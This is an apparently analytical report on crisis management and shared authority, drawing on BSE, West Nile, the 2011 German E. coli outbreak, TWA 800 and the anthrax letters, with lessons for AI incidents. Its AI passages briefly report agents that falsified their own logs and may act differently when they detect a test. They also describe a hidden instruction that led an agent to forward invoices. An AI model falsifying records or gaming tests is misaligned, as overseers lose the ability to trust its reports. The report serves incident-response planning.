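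Even a leader with full authority may struggle to direct a large response. Boin argued in a 2009 article that nobody can run one step by step from a single centre, because too much stands between a decision and its execution in the field. This argument still leaves room for a central body that makes only a few decisions, such as whether a model may restart.

Boin also retreats from his strongest claim later in the 2018 article, writing that coordination "may work" among parties with "instant trust", meaning that one party acts first without being sure the others will reciprocate. The defensible, narrower conclusion is that ordinary coordination fails when the parties cannot identify or do not trust each other, and ordinary command fails when no one has authority that they all accept. Both conditions are common in AI incidents, but planners can work on them beforehand.

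### What policymakers perceived in 81 cases

The argument about time depends on how crises look to those who manage them. Hermann and Dayton (2009), in *Transboundary Crises through the Eyes of Policymakers*, examined this in 81 cases, from the Bhopal chemical leak to the Thai currency crisis of 1997. Graduate students at Syracuse University had written more than 100 case studies to a set framework, choosing events that the research literature and informed observers regarded as transboundary crises. A working group discarded about 30% as too thin or incomplete. Two trained coders then coded each remaining case on a list of variables, and the working group settled their disagreements.

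Policymakers saw a high threat in 77 of the 81 cases. Hermann and Dayton sorted those 77 by whether the triggering event came as a surprise and whether the policymakers felt they had to act at once.

| How policymakers saw the event | Cases | Authority moved to the top | Unsure what kind of crisis it was | Medium or high uncertainty over who was in charge | One dominant interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
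| Expected, with time to act | 39 | 46% | 73% | 71% | 83% |
| A surprise, with time to act | 16 | 67% | 65% | 65% | 75% |
| Expected, with little time | 7 | 67% | 62% | 46% | 92% |
| A surprise, with little time | 15 | 61% | 47% | 47% | 100% |

Only 15 of the 77 cases fitted the textbook picture of a crisis as a threatening, urgent surprise. In 55 cases (71%), policymakers thought they had time, which counts against the claim that a crisis always leaves too little time to negotiate who is in charge. But the cases with the most warning and time also had the most doubt about who was in charge. Time alone evidently does not settle the question, perhaps because it lets more organizations join the argument.

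Policymakers who were both surprised and hurried were the most certain of what they faced, and in every such case one interpretation dominated. They also relied most on earlier decisions. Hermann and Dayton infer that these policymakers would find it hardest to notice a mistake. For planning around reclassification, this suggests that responders who feel sure in the first hours may most need someone outside the group to check their diagnosis. It is still an inference, because the study recorded how policymakers first saw each event and did not track whether they changed their minds.

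The design can show that perceptions and ways of deciding tended to go together, but not that one caused the other, because an event that truly was sudden and simple might produce both certainty and quick decisions. The students also knew the outcomes when they worked out what policymakers had perceived. Choosing well-known crises leaves out those that officials settled quietly, and without a comparison group of ordinary crises the study cannot show what is special about crossing boundaries. It also does not test whether centralising works, because it measured success by the policymakers' own opinion.

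Hermann and Dayton also used a loose statistical threshold, the 10% level, so about one test in ten would pass even if there were no real relationships. One row of their table has only seven cases, and some of its percentages cannot be shares of seven. They report 92%, for example, but six out of seven is 86% and seven out of seven is 100%. The percentages may count something other than cases, such as separate decisions, but Hermann and Dayton do not explain this.

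### BSE in Britain, 1986–1996

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", was a slower emergency. Government vets identified this fatal brain disease in British cattle in 1986. It spread because farmers fed cattle protein recycled from other animals, so it looked like a farming problem, and the Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food took charge. The government banned such feed in 1988, and a year later banned the offal it thought most dangerous from human food. On 20 March 1996 it announced that BSE had probably passed to people as a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder. A week later the European Commission banned exports of British beef, and by May the British government was obstructing EU business in protest.

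The change from farming problem to health problem was mostly a change in knowledge, since people had been eating infected beef for years, whereas the trade dispute was a new event. *The BSE inquiry* (Phillips, Bridgeman and Ferguson-Smith, 2000), the report of a public inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips, examines what officials did up to the day of the announcement, so it offers good evidence on the first change and little on the second. When the inquiry's members signed the report, more than 80 people had died or were thought to be dying, and over 170,000 cattle had died or been destroyed because of the disease.

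The BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) credits the government with sensible measures but criticises delays and poor enforcement. The original classification still had practical effects long after officials began taking precautions in case BSE could kill people, because they did not mention that possibility to those who had to carry out and enforce the precautions. People have less reason to follow a rule strictly if they believe it protects only against a cattle disease. The government also reassured the public that beef was safe. The inquiry found that the government had not lied, because it believed the risk was remote, but that people felt betrayed when the announcement came.

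According to BBC News, the inquiry found that poor communication had left the Department of Health unaware of growing evidence of a link with the human disease. Ministers and officials also had no plan for what to do if scientists confirmed the link. A plan could have set out what the health department would take over, and on what evidence, without predicting that the link would be confirmed.

BSE fits the theory's description of a crisis with a long hidden phase and a sudden escalation, but it fits the argument against coordination and command much less well. Everyone knew that a disease in food might concern the health department, and the two departments had almost ten years to agree on their roles. They lacked shared sense-making and a scaling procedure, so the case does support the list of capacities. Outside expertise did not fill the gap, and the inquiry concluded that ministers sometimes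 waited for independent scientists when the government could have decided faster and better by itself.

The agriculture ministry, the first owner, also had an interest in the answer. It looked after the farming industry as well as the safety of its products, and proof of a danger to people would devastate beef farmers. The inquiry found that the ministry did not have a policy of favouring producers over consumers, but critics disagree. The New Statesman reports that when a committee set up in 1988 worried about pigs eating contaminated feed, the ministry insisted that pigs were outside its remit, then presented the committee's silence as proof that pigs posed no risk. It also quotes Erik Millstone, an expert on BSE policy, who says the ministry tried to avoid research that might produce unwelcome findings.

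Both accounts could be partly right. The inquiry's finding concerns policy, and an official can follow an even-handed policy yet be slow to look for evidence that would ruin the industry he oversees. Disbelief is a simpler explanation and requires no bias towards farmers. The Independent quotes the report's judgement of those in authority: "In their heart of hearts they felt that it would never happen". Self-interest and sincere disbelief would have produced much the same behaviour, and the remedy for both is similar, which is to give a body with different duties access to the evidence early enough to disagree. The same applies to an AI developer that investigates its own model, as OpenAI did, because it has a product to protect and may also sincerely believe the product is safe.

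### Who answers for a shared failure

When many bodies share a response, each may be able to show that it did its own part even though the response failed in the gaps between them. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. According to The Independent, the BSE report criticised almost everyone in authority. That is fair if almost everyone made mistakes, but it leaves the public with nobody in particular to hold responsible.

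The inquiry could be more specific where one office had a defined task. In *BSE*, Driver (2000) reports the inquiry's finding that Keith Meldrum, the chief veterinary officer, had not properly considered how banned protein might contaminate other feed in the mills. Responsibility for keeping another department informed was harder to assign. The agriculture minister, Nick Brown, told the Commons that the inquiry had rejected the evidence of two former Cabinet ministers on communication between departments and contingency planning (Hansard, 2001). Brown's party had been in opposition during the crisis, so he had a political reason to dwell on this. But if former ministers and a judge disagreed about who should have told whom, the duty had probably never been clear enough.

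In the 81 cases, policymakers engaged in what Hermann and Dayton call the "blame game" in 40% to 50% of the crises they had anticipated, compared with 18% of those that were both surprising and urgent. When a crisis was foreseen, people have reason to ask who should have acted. AI developers have published many warnings about agents that exceed their limits, so they can expect the same question if such an incident occurs.

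Giving one body the lead makes the answer clearer only if somebody can hold that body to account, and Boin criticises the European Central Bank on this point. Dividing the lead also causes problems. During Europe's electricity crises in the winters of 2016 and 2017, Bulgaria stopped exchanging power with its neighbours. Grid operators had technical arrangements for working together, but according to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Transboundary crisis management in the European Union*, no mechanism existed for coordinating the political decisions.

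In *Governance, coordination, and accountability in public health emergency preparedness and response*, Sasie, Alava and colleagues (2026) reviewed 77 sources and found reports of slow responses alongside overlapping mandates and unclear authority. They did not assess the quality of the sources or test what caused the delays, and they found that neither central nor decentralised control was better everywhere. The structure may therefore matter less than whether each task has a named owner. Parallel responsibilities, in which several bodies each lead one task at the same time, can meet that condition if informing the other bodies is also one of the tasks.

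Britain's main structural response to BSE was the Food Standards Agency, which made food safety advice independent of the agriculture ministry. Other lessons did not last as well. In 2001, within months of the BSE inquiry's report, foot-and-mouth disease broke out among British livestock. Malcolm Ferguson-Smith, one of the inquiry's three members, said that the task force handling the outbreak had overlooked the inquiry's recommendations. Just Food reported his warning that the very expensive 16-volume report was in danger of going unused.

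## Acting on a diagnosis that may be wrong

The British government had almost ten years to prepare for the possibility that BSE could infect people. Most responders have days or hours and cannot wait until they are sure. They act on a working diagnosis, their best current explanation of the event, until they find a better one. Doctors do this routinely. A doctor who suspects bacterial meningitis gives antibiotics without waiting for test results, but tries to take a blood sample first because the drugs can destroy the evidence needed to check the diagnosis.

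To keep a diagnosis open to revision, someone has to preserve the evidence, and someone has to be free to test other explanations while everyone else acts on the first. Nobody clearly had the job of testing other explanations during the disease outbreaks in New York in 1999 and Germany in 2011. The wrong diagnosis did little damage in New York, but in Germany it helped to start a trade dispute.

### New York, 1999

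On 23 August 1999 a specialist at Flushing Hospital in Queens called the city health department about elderly patients with signs of brain inflammation and unusual muscle weakness. City staff interviewed families and found mosquitoes breeding in patients' backyards. On 3 September the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) announced that the cause was St. Louis encephalitis, a mosquito-borne virus known in much of the United States but never before caught in New York City. The city began spraying against mosquitoes the same day.

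The cause was in fact West Nile virus, which nobody had found in the Western Hemisphere before. The CDC took 24 days to correct the announcement. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, reconstructed those days in *West Nile Virus Outbreak* (2000) from documents and interviews, so some of the dates depend on officials' memories. Doctors confirmed 62 cases, and seven patients died. The state, the city and four counties spent more than $14 million on protective measures between late August and October.

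Birds had been dying since early summer. By the end of August the state's wildlife pathologist had examined about 400 of them without finding a common cause. The pathologist worked for the environmental agency, other bodies handled livestock and pets, and none of them was responsible for zoo animals. Evidence against the diagnosis of St. Louis encephalitis therefore built up in several places.

| Evidence that did not fit | Who held it | When | Why the diagnosis stood |
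|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic tests of patients' samples found no St. Louis virus | State health laboratory | From 31 August | The CDC's antibody tests were positive |
| Crows and zoo birds were dying, some with damaged brains | State wildlife pathologist, Bronx Zoo | August to 9 September | The CDC considered the bird deaths unrelated |
| A virus from the birds did not match St. Louis | Two federal animal-health laboratories | 14–15 September | Neither could identify it, and the CDC received no sample until 21 September |

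The CDC treated the bird and human outbreaks as separate because St. Louis encephalitis was not known to kill birds. It was right about that. When a state vet asked colleagues elsewhere on 7 September, none had seen birds die in a St. Louis outbreak. But the bird deaths could mean either that the birds had another disease or that the patients did not have St. Louis encephalitis. Officials who already trusted the diagnosis concluded that the birds had another disease. On 10 September a CDC ecologist told the city that the two outbreaks were probably a coincidence.

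The laboratory results also fit more than one virus. Antibody tests for St. Louis encephalitis react to related viruses, including West Nile. A negative genetic test is weak evidence alone, because a sample may contain too little virus to detect. But a positive antibody test, repeated negative genetic tests and dead birds together suggest a close relative of the St. Louis virus. The CDC had heard something of all three by 4 September, although the last two amounted to an early negative result and a question from a city epidemiologist. Poor communication therefore explains only part of the delay. The CDC was also one of only two or three American laboratories with the materials to test for West Nile, but it left that virus out of the first round because there were about 30 candidates and the first result seemed to fit. Other experts told GAO that this was reasonable.

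Much of the rest was logistics. The state health laboratory could not test birds and referred the wildlife pathologist elsewhere. Laboratories twice held back shipments so that samples would not be in transit over a weekend. The CDC's laboratory, which normally received 10 to 20 samples a year from New York, received more than 1,200 and spent its time determining which patients had the disease it had already diagnosed.

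The diagnosis began to change partly by luck. On 15 September researchers at a meeting in Albany about unexplained encephalitis heard that a federal laboratory had found an unidentified virus in New York's birds. State officials, whose own tests kept coming back negative, sent patients' brain tissue to a researcher at the University of California, Irvine. On 21 September a Connecticut laboratory reported St. Louis virus in a dead crow. The identification was wrong, but the report still helped because it implied that whatever was infecting people could also kill birds. The head of the city's disease bureau did not learn until 22 September that the wildlife pathologist was finding encephalitis in birds. On 23 September the CDC's retests showed a strong reaction to West Nile virus, and the Irvine results soon agreed.

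The CDC objected that a draft of GAO's review gave too much credit to the bird evidence, since tests on human samples were producing the same result at the same time. GAO added more about those tests but maintained that the bird evidence was critical to the timing. In both versions, much of the pressure to reconsider came from people outside the main response.

The mistake hardly affected the spraying, which was the right treatment for both viruses. Afterwards officials added advice to avoid mosquitoes that bite by day, because they can also carry West Nile. The mistake also created some less visible risks. Zoo staff were cutting open infected birds without knowing what they were handling, and one vet had pricked himself with a needle while putting down a flamingo. Concentrating on one disease could also have delayed other patients' diagnoses. When the state laboratory tested 95 people with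 suspected viral infections, 16 had a virus other than West Nile.

### Germany, 2011

On 19 May 2011 Hamburg's health authority asked the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's federal public health institute, to help with three children who had haemolytic uraemic syndrome (HUS), a complication of some *E. coli* infections that damages the kidneys. When the institute's team arrived the next day, it found that adults were ill too and case numbers were rising fast. The institute's *Final presentation and evaluation of epidemiological findings in the EHEC O104:H4 Outbreak* (2011) counts 3,842 cases in Germany, including 855 of HUS, and 53 deaths. The source was sprouts that a farm in Lower Saxony had grown from Egyptian fenugreek seeds. According to *EHEC outbreak 2011* (2011), an opinion from Germany's risk assessment institute (BfR), investigators never determined how the bacteria reached the seeds.

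Sprouts had caused earlier outbreaks, and the team asked about them in its first interviews. Only 3 of 12 patients remembered eating any. Investigators normally set aside a food that cannot explain a large share of the cases, because if they test too many foods, some will appear linked to the illness by chance. The team's first full study linked the illness to raw tomatoes, cucumbers and lettuce, and on 25 May the authorities advised people in northern Germany to avoid all three.

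On 26 May Hamburg's public laboratory reported dangerous *E. coli* in cucumbers. The European Commission alerted all member states that evening to organic cucumbers from two Spanish provinces, according to a question in the European Parliament's *Food contamination by E.coli bacteria* (2011). In its notice, published by a Dutch website as *Europees waarschuwingssysteem volksgezondheid in werking na uitbraak e-coli in en rond Duitsland*, the Commission called them one of the "confirmed sources".

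The strain of bacteria did not fit the diagnosis. Laboratories had identified the patients' bacteria as the rare type O104 by 25 May, so everyone involved could have known to check the cucumbers for it, but nobody had finished that check when the alert went out. By 31 May, Just Food reported, tests had shown that the cucumbers carried a different strain. On 1 June the European Commission (2011) announced that neither German nor Spanish tests had found O104 and withdrew the alert. Taking the cucumbers off sale was still reasonable, because some did carry a toxin-producing *E. coli*, but it was a mistake to call them a confirmed source before the strains had been compared.

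Correcting the error did not undo its effects. Spain put its producers' losses at €200 million a week and threatened legal action against Germany, according to Farming News' *Fallout from E Coli Scare is affecting farmers across the EU* (2011). Trade bodies demanded that Hamburg's health minister resign. Russia had already banned raw vegetables from Germany and Spain, and on 2 June, the day after the Commission cleared the cucumbers, it extended the ban to the whole EU. The EU called this disproportionate, and the dispute complicated Russia's negotiations to join the World Trade Organization, according to the Associated Press' *Russia to resume buying Dutch, Belgian vegetables* (2011). Russia began to lift the ban on 28 June.

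In Germany the event itself changed along with the responders' knowledge of it, whereas in New York only the knowledge had changed. The German responders had helped to cause a new kind of harm in other countries, though they were probably not the only cause. A Welsh agriculture minister blamed the Russian ban on premature German statements about Spanish cucumbers (Davies, 2011). But Russia extended its ban when nobody knew the true source, and a government facing an unexplained deadly outbreak might have closed its border even without those statements.

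The cost of the false accusation is equally hard to estimate. *EU Tallies Human & Economic Damages From O104 Outbreak* (Food Safety News, 2012), which describes a Commission review, reports that growers across the EU lost €812.6 million and that the EU reimbursed €178.2 million. *Bureaucracy in (non) action* (barfblog), which reproduces a summary of the review, dates the losses to the first two weeks and adds that the Russian ban affected trade worth €600 million a year. Some of this damage would have happened without the cucumber alert. In the Robert Koch Institute's survey of 1,831 people in northern Germany, 76% had wholly or partly given up raw vegetables after the warning of 25 May, which singled out no country. Only about a fifth of them soon returned to eating as much as before once the authorities lifted that warning.

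Better evidence came from records that did not depend on patients' memories. Investigators identified ten groups who had eaten at one restaurant, used its booking lists and photographs of the dishes to establish what each person had ordered, and asked the chef what went into every dish. Of the 152 diners analysed, 115 had been served sprouts, including all 31 who fell ill. In another study, researchers went back to eight patients who had denied eating sprouts or were unsure, and three now said they definitely had. Food inspectors then traced 41 clusters of cases, all to the same farm. On 10 June the authorities lifted the warning about salad vegetables and told people to avoid sprouts. Laboratories had little part in this. Food Safety News' *Europe's O104 Outbreak* (2011) reported that they tested more than 10,000 food samples without finding the outbreak strain.

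Outside experts quoted in Food Safety News' *As Germany Outbreak Ebbs, Questions Linger* (2011) thought the search took far too long. The institute set sprouts aside early and defends that decision as standard method. It has an interest in doing so, but the figures partly support it, because the case against a food is weak when a quarter of patients report eating it. The flaw in its reasoning was to treat memory as a good measure of what people had eaten, when sprouts are often a garnish that nobody notices.

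The Polish research institute OSW noted that critics inside and outside Germany complained both that the government had informed people too late and that it had released unverified data. Both complaints can be fair, because naming the supplier responsible requires more proof than warning people to avoid salad.

### When to act before knowing

Suppose responders think an event is probably mild but might be of a worse kind. Let *p* be the chance that it is the worse kind, *L* the extra loss from waiting if it is, and *C* the loss from acting now. Acting leads to a loss of *C* whichever kind the event is. The average loss from waiting is *p* × *L*, since waiting does no harm if the event is mild. Responders should therefore act if *p* × *L* is greater than *C*.

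In an invented example, a retailer uses an AI agent to issue refunds, and one afternoon the agent pays a dozen customers twice. Engineers suspect a software fault but see a 10% chance that an outsider is steering the agent. They will know by morning, after reading the logs. An outsider could take €600,000 overnight, so the expected loss from leaving the agent running is 10% of that, or €60,000. Suspending it until morning would cost €20,000 in staff time and late refunds. The retailer should therefore suspend the agent, even though the suspension will probably prove unnecessary.

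That evening a manager also proposes freezing the account of every customer who received a refund that week. If an outsider is responsible, the freeze would save a further €400,000 that might otherwise disappear before morning. It would cost €150,000 in compensation and lost business. Now *p* × *L* is €40,000, less than *C*, so the retailer should wait. If a first look at the logs raises the chance of an outsider to 50% and the same money is still at risk, *p* × *L* becomes €200,000 and the retailer should freeze the accounts.

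The working diagnosis and its probability were the same for both decisions that evening, but the rule supported one action and not the other because it applies to each action separately. Responders can therefore take a minor step on evidence too weak to justify a major one. They can also rearrange the rule and check whether *p* is greater than *C* divided by *L*. For the suspension, that threshold is about 3%. Two engineers who cannot agree whether the chance that an outsider is involved is 5% or 20% can still agree that it is above 3%.

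In New York, officials did not need to know which virus they had, because spraying made sense for either. In Germany, withdrawing the suspect batches and naming Spain carried very different risks. People in the worst-affected region had already been advised to avoid all raw cucumbers, so naming Spain could prevent few further infections there, although it may have protected buyers elsewhere. Wrongly naming Spain would do great harm, and a decisive test was days away. The rule would have favoured withdrawing the batches quickly and waiting to use the word "confirmed". This is easier to see now than it was on 26 May, when hundreds of people were ill.

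The rule assumes that acting prevents the whole loss, so if a step would prevent only half of it, responders should halve *L*. They should also count only the loss they expect before better evidence arrives, because using the total worst-case damage makes almost any action look justified. Even then, someone who imagines a large enough catastrophe can justify a drastic step when that catastrophe is very unlikely. Responders can partly guard against this by asking whether a smaller step would remove most of the same risk.

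The problem is harder when different people bear *C* and *L*. Hamburg's officials had to answer for deaths in Hamburg, while growers in Almería bore the cost of a false accusation. An official who counts only local losses will act too readily, and a company will wait too long if it bears the cost of stopping its product while strangers bear the harm.

### What false alarms cost

If the retailer suspends its agent at every 10% alert, nine suspensions in ten will be unnecessary. The policy is still worthwhile at first, because ten suspensions cost €200,000 and prevent an average loss of €600,000. But *C* may rise above €20,000 as customers tire of late refunds and staff stop volunteering for night shifts. If each suspension comes to cost €70,000, a 10% alert no longer justifies one, since *p* × *L* is only €60,000. Making the alerts more sensitive can have a similar effect by lowering *p*.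 If the extra alerts are mostly false alarms and *p* falls to 2%, *p* × *L* drops to €12,000, which is below even the original cost of a suspension.

Staff time is also limited. Suppose a proper check takes six hours of staff time and the team has 60 hours a week, enough for ten alerts. If 30 alerts arrive, the team has only two hours per alert. If three of the 30 are real and hurried checks miss half of the real ones, the retailer loses an average of €900,000 a week, far more than the team's wages. Responders under that strain may also learn to expect an innocent explanation, as OpenAI's staff may have done when they let an evaluation continue on 27 June 2026.

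The West Nile outbreak put this kind of strain on New York City's surveillance unit, which had about eight people for more than 50 diseases. The city investigated 710 suspected cases, and other health departments in the state investigated 229. Only about one in 15 of all these cases proved to be West Nile. The checks were sensible, but they took up the time of people the city also needed for other work. Daily conference calls, which sometimes involved more than 100 people and lasted two hours or more, also took up their time. GAO found that key officials had less time to investigate as a result.

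Extra vigilance can lead people to report more problems that are unrelated to the incident. During the German outbreak, doctors and laboratories reported 719 dangerous *E. coli* infections that were not part of it, compared with a median of 218 over the same period in the previous five years. The Robert Koch Institute attributes the increase to people looking harder. A developer should probably expect a similar increase after a well-known AI incident, when staff start reporting oddities they would once have ignored.

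Using a crude filter to reduce the number of reports can discard important evidence. New York City's hotline took about 150,000 calls in under eight weeks. A city epidemiologist first heard about the dead birds from calls to that hotline and comments at a news conference. A filter that passed on only calls about sick people would have saved a lot of work but discarded one of the best clues. It is safer to use a first check that takes less work, and to group alerts that seem to share a cause so that staff can decide on 30 of them at once.

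### What carries over to AI incidents

AI investigators have a great advantage over epidemiologists because they can rerun an incident with the suspected cause removed. Investigators of the restaurant outbreak could not feed sprouts to half the customers to see who fell ill. In the invoice case, where an outsider hid an instruction to forward a batch of invoices, engineers can run the agent again on the same files without the suspicious line. A single run proves little, because agents' outputs vary by chance. But if the agent forwards the batch in most of 20 runs with the line and in none of 20 without it, the line is almost certainly the cause. A replay can also mislead if the developer has updated the model or if a website the agent visited has since changed.

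Logs are also like the restaurant's booking lists in that they don't rely on anyone's memory, but their usefulness depends on how much detail they record. In Frankfurt, investigators used till records from two company canteens to link the outbreak to the salad bar. But the tills had not recorded what people put on their plates, and by the time investigators suspected sprouts, it was too late to ask. Similarly, if a log lists an agent's emails but not the documents it read, investigators can't use the log to find an instruction hidden in one of those documents.

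The comparison with disease fails in an important way, because an agent, unlike a virus, may be able to change or delete the record of what it did. Some agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified parts of their records. Investigators therefore need a copy of the logs that the agent could not have altered. A model may also behave differently in a replay if something in its surroundings suggests a test, so good behavior in a replay is weaker evidence than repeated misbehavior. An agent's own explanation of its conduct deserves at least as much doubt as a patient's memory of what they ate.

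The timing differs too. People who ate the German sprouts typically fell ill about eight days later, so new illnesses had already peaked when the first public warning came. An agent's actions can appear in a log within seconds, but the agent can do a great deal of harm in the hours before anyone reads the log. However, its operator can usually suspend it, which no health authority can do to a virus. *C* is therefore often low for AI incidents, and responders can act on weaker suspicions, unless the agent is doing something that people urgently depend on.

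New York's difficulty with the birds could easily recur in an AI incident. The evidence against the working diagnosis may be with a customer-support desk, a supplier or a different testing team, none of whom would normally join a call about a security breach. Asking them what they have seen takes little effort, and a scheduled review of the classification is a good time to do it. Someone outside the daily response should also have time to test a rival explanation. Some officials thought the Irvine laboratory could do this in 1999 because it was not busy testing hundreds of patients. But the CDC's main laboratory for the outbreak did not know at first that the samples had gone there, and the arrangement added to confusion about who was testing what. Whoever leads the response should at least know about the second investigation.

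## Who is in charge when an accident may be a crime or an attack

On 17 July 1996 a TWA Boeing 747 exploded off Long Island twelve minutes after leaving New York for Paris, killing all 230 people on board. Two US agencies examined the wreckage. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, wanted to know whether other 747s were in danger, while the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) wanted to know whether someone had destroyed the plane. Each agency knew from the start that the other was investigating, whereas the laboratories that dealt with West Nile virus three years later often did not know what the others were doing. Even so, the FBI and the NTSB failed to share some of what they learned.

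### TWA Flight 800

In August 2000 the NTSB concluded that fuel vapour had exploded in the centre wing tank of TWA 800, most likely because of a short circuit, though the board could not be certain. A bomb or a missile had been a reasonable first guess. AIN's *TWA 800... 10 years later* (2006) describes how the debris covered more of the seabed than accident investigators were used to and the aircraft had clearly broken up in flight, which made terrorism look more likely. Laboratories also found traces of explosives on a few pieces of wreckage, and many witnesses had seen a streak of light, which the NTSB thought was the burning aircraft. The FBI ended its active investigation in November 1997 without finding a crime.

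The law at the time gave the NTSB's investigations priority over those of other agencies, but in practice the FBI ran the investigation of TWA Flight 800. FBI officials later acknowledged that the bureau had decided what the NTSB would be told and when, according to GAO's *ATF Report on TWA Flight 800* (1999). The NTSB's chairman, James Hall, partly blamed personalities. He thought James Kallstrom, who headed the FBI's New York office, had been too forceful for the NTSB officials at the scene.

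GAO traced the handling of a report by a third agency, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF), whose fire investigators concluded in January 1997 that a mechanical failure in the fuel tank had probably caused the explosion. When ATF tried to deliver the report in March, Kallstrom at first refused it, then accepted it reluctantly but did not want the NTSB to have it. A senior Treasury official, an old friend of Kallstrom's, ordered ATF to give the report only to the FBI and assumed that the FBI would pass it on. The investigators disagreed but obeyed. The FBI later produced an unsigned covering letter as proof that it had sent the report to the NTSB, though its officials conceded that the report might never have gone out.

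Someone at ATF had given the NTSB an unofficial copy, but the board could not cite it in public. This restriction mattered because the board had recommended design changes in December 1996 and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI Accused of Risking Safety in TWA 800 Case*, was almost alone in publicly supporting the fuel-tank explanation early the next year. At a Senate hearing in 1999, one witness read from notes written at the time, which described the FBI as "risking hundreds of lives". The accusation is hard to test. The Federal Aviation Administration, which sets safety rules for airlines, did not issue its main rule on flammable fuel tanks until 2008, so a withheld report can explain only a small part of the delay.

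The NTSB lets manufacturers and airlines join its investigations as "parties" because they know the aircraft best. The FBI's Kallstrom and his successor saw a built-in conflict of interest in this and worried about sharing sensitive information with the board. Their concern could justify withholding a suspect's name, but it is a weaker reason to withhold an expert opinion about a type of fuel tank that many other aircraft had.

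### A switch that depends on intent

Congress changed the law in 2000. A new paragraph, 49 U.S.C. 1131(a)(2)(B), sets out when the NTSB must give way:

1. The Attorney General, who heads the Justice Department and therefore the FBI, consults the NTSB's chairman.
2. The Attorney General determines that circumstances "reasonably indicate" that an intentional criminal act may have caused the accident, and notifies the board.
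3. The board gives up investigative priority to the FBI.
4. The board keeps its authority to continue its own investigation.

This handover of priority requires little evidence. Nobody has to prove a crime or name a suspect, but a senior official has to make a formal decision. An agent at the scene can therefore no longer take over by default. Under another paragraph, if a federal law enforcement agency merely suspects an intentional crime, the NTSB keeps priority but must help to preserve the evidence.

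Two events soon tested the law. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the FBI led the investigation of all four crashes, and the NTSB gave technical help. Two months later, American Airlines Flight 587 crashed in Queens and killed 265 people. The NTSB kept the lead, even though many people assumed the crash was another terrorist attack, and found that the co-pilot's use of the rudder had torn off the tail fin.

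However, the paragraph does not require the FBI to share what it finds, which was the main complaint about the TWA 800 investigation. It also does not describe how priority returns to the NTSB if the suspicion of a crime proves wrong. Even a justified criminal investigation can do harm. A witness at a U.S. House hearing argued that employees stop talking once they fear that admitting a mistake could send them to prison. Accident investigators depend on such admissions more than prosecutors do, because they need to understand mistakes that were not crimes.

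### The anthrax letters

While the FBI was investigating the September 11 attacks, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Twenty-two people fell ill, and five of the eleven who had inhaled the spores died.

On 4 October 2001, officials announced the first diagnosis in the anthrax attacks, that of Robert Stevens, a photo editor in Florida. The federal health secretary called it an isolated case and mentioned that Stevens had recently drunk from a stream. Within days investigators found spores at his workplace, and the FBI took over the building. The attack had in fact begun weeks earlier. Several people in New York and New Jersey had developed sores on their skin in September, but doctors recognised these as anthrax only after the news from Florida.

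From then on, the event was both a health emergency and a criminal investigation. Health officials and investigators could not wait for each other to finish, and they needed access to the same powder, envelopes and patients for different purposes.

| Evidence | What health officials needed | What the FBI needed |
|---|---|---|
| The powder | Fast tests, even if these used some of it up: which drugs would work, and how easily it spread through the air | An unspoiled sample, with a record of everyone who had handled it |
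| The letters' route | A list of everyone who might have breathed in spores | The place where the sender had posted them |
| Patients | Frank answers about where they had been | Statements that would stand up in court |
| Findings | Quick publication, so that doctors could recognise new cases | Secrecy about details that only the culprit would know |

The worst failure concerned the letter to Senator Tom Daschle, which an aide opened on 15 October. Staff in the Capitol got antibiotics almost at once, but the Brentwood mail centre in Washington, which had handled the letter, stayed open until 21 October, and two of its workers died. Health officials had believed that a sealed envelope would not release enough spores to endanger the people who sorted it. The FBI had sent the powder to an army laboratory, where scientists saw how easily it floated, and health officials later complained that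 they were slow to receive this information. Faster sharing might have led someone to question the belief about envelopes, but it might not have saved the two men, because hardly anyone had experience of anthrax in the post.

The last anthrax patient died in November 2001, but the FBI did not close its case until February 2010. It concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the army laboratory that had helped to examine the powder, had acted alone. Ivins had killed himself in 2008, before any trial. A 2011 National Research Council review found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores had come from. Health officials had good reason to want answers the same day, but investigators also needed to protect samples that they would argue over for a decade.

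The FBI and the CDC afterwards wrote a joint handbook and began training their staff together. Health workers learn how to record who has handled a sample, so that their tests do not ruin it as evidence. Both sides agree in advance on signs that should make one call the other, such as a disease with no natural explanation. They can also interview a patient together, so that the patient doesn't have to answer the same questions twice. But a patient who has been somewhere illegal may tell a doctor and not an FBI agent, so the handbook also allows separate interviews.

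### Handover, single leadership and parallel responsibilities

Successive presidents have divided the lead in different ways when an emergency may also be an attack. Bill Clinton issued directive PDD-39 in June 1995, two months after the Oklahoma City bombing. It put the FBI in charge of "crisis management", which meant stopping an attack and catching those responsible. It put the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in charge of "consequence management", which meant protecting people and restoring services. Under the plan that carried out the directive, the FBI held the overall lead until the Attorney General transferred it to FEMA.

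A handover suits an emergency with distinct phases, such as a hostage-taking, where the police have to end the siege before anyone can repair the building. Everyone knows who is in charge at any moment. But someone has to recognize when to hand over, and an attack may not look like one. In 1984 members of a religious commune in Oregon put salmonella into restaurant salad bars and made 751 people ill. Health investigators blamed food handlers, and the truth came out only about a year later. The anthrax letters showed another weakness. People were falling ill while the attacker was still at large, so there was no point between the crisis and its consequences at which to hand over.

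George W. Bush's directive HSPD-5 of February 2003 treated the two kinds of management as one function. It made the Secretary of Homeland Security the principal federal official for managing domestic incidents. The secretary coordinates the federal response if any of four conditions is met: another federal agency asks for help, state and local authorities are overwhelmed and ask for it, more than one federal agency becomes substantially involved, or the president orders it. None of these conditions depends on what caused the incident, so nobody has to decide whether it was a crime before the secretary takes charge. Leadership was still partly divided, because the Attorney General kept the lead in criminal investigations of terrorism.

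A single leader is most useful when agencies disagree and someone must decide, or when they compete for the same helicopters. This arrangement typically fails when the leader has authority but doesn't know what is happening. For example, during Hurricane Katrina, the first major test of HSPD-5, federal leaders were slow to learn of the flooding in New Orleans.

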